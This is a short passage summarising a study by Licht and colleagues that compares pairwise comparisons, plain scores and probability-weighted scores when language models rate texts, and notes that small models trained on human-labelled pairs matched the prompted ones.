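Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons measured the texts better than plain scores, but weighted scores did better than both. The pairwise verdicts were already averaged over different orders, so position bias doesn't explain the result. Weighting requires access to the model's probabilities, and it helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as the larger Llama model often did.

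The team also trained smaller models on as few as 1,000 pairs labeled by people, and these matched or beat the prompted models. The smaller models work like reward models, so presentation order can't affect how they score a new text, though it can still bias the labels they learn from.
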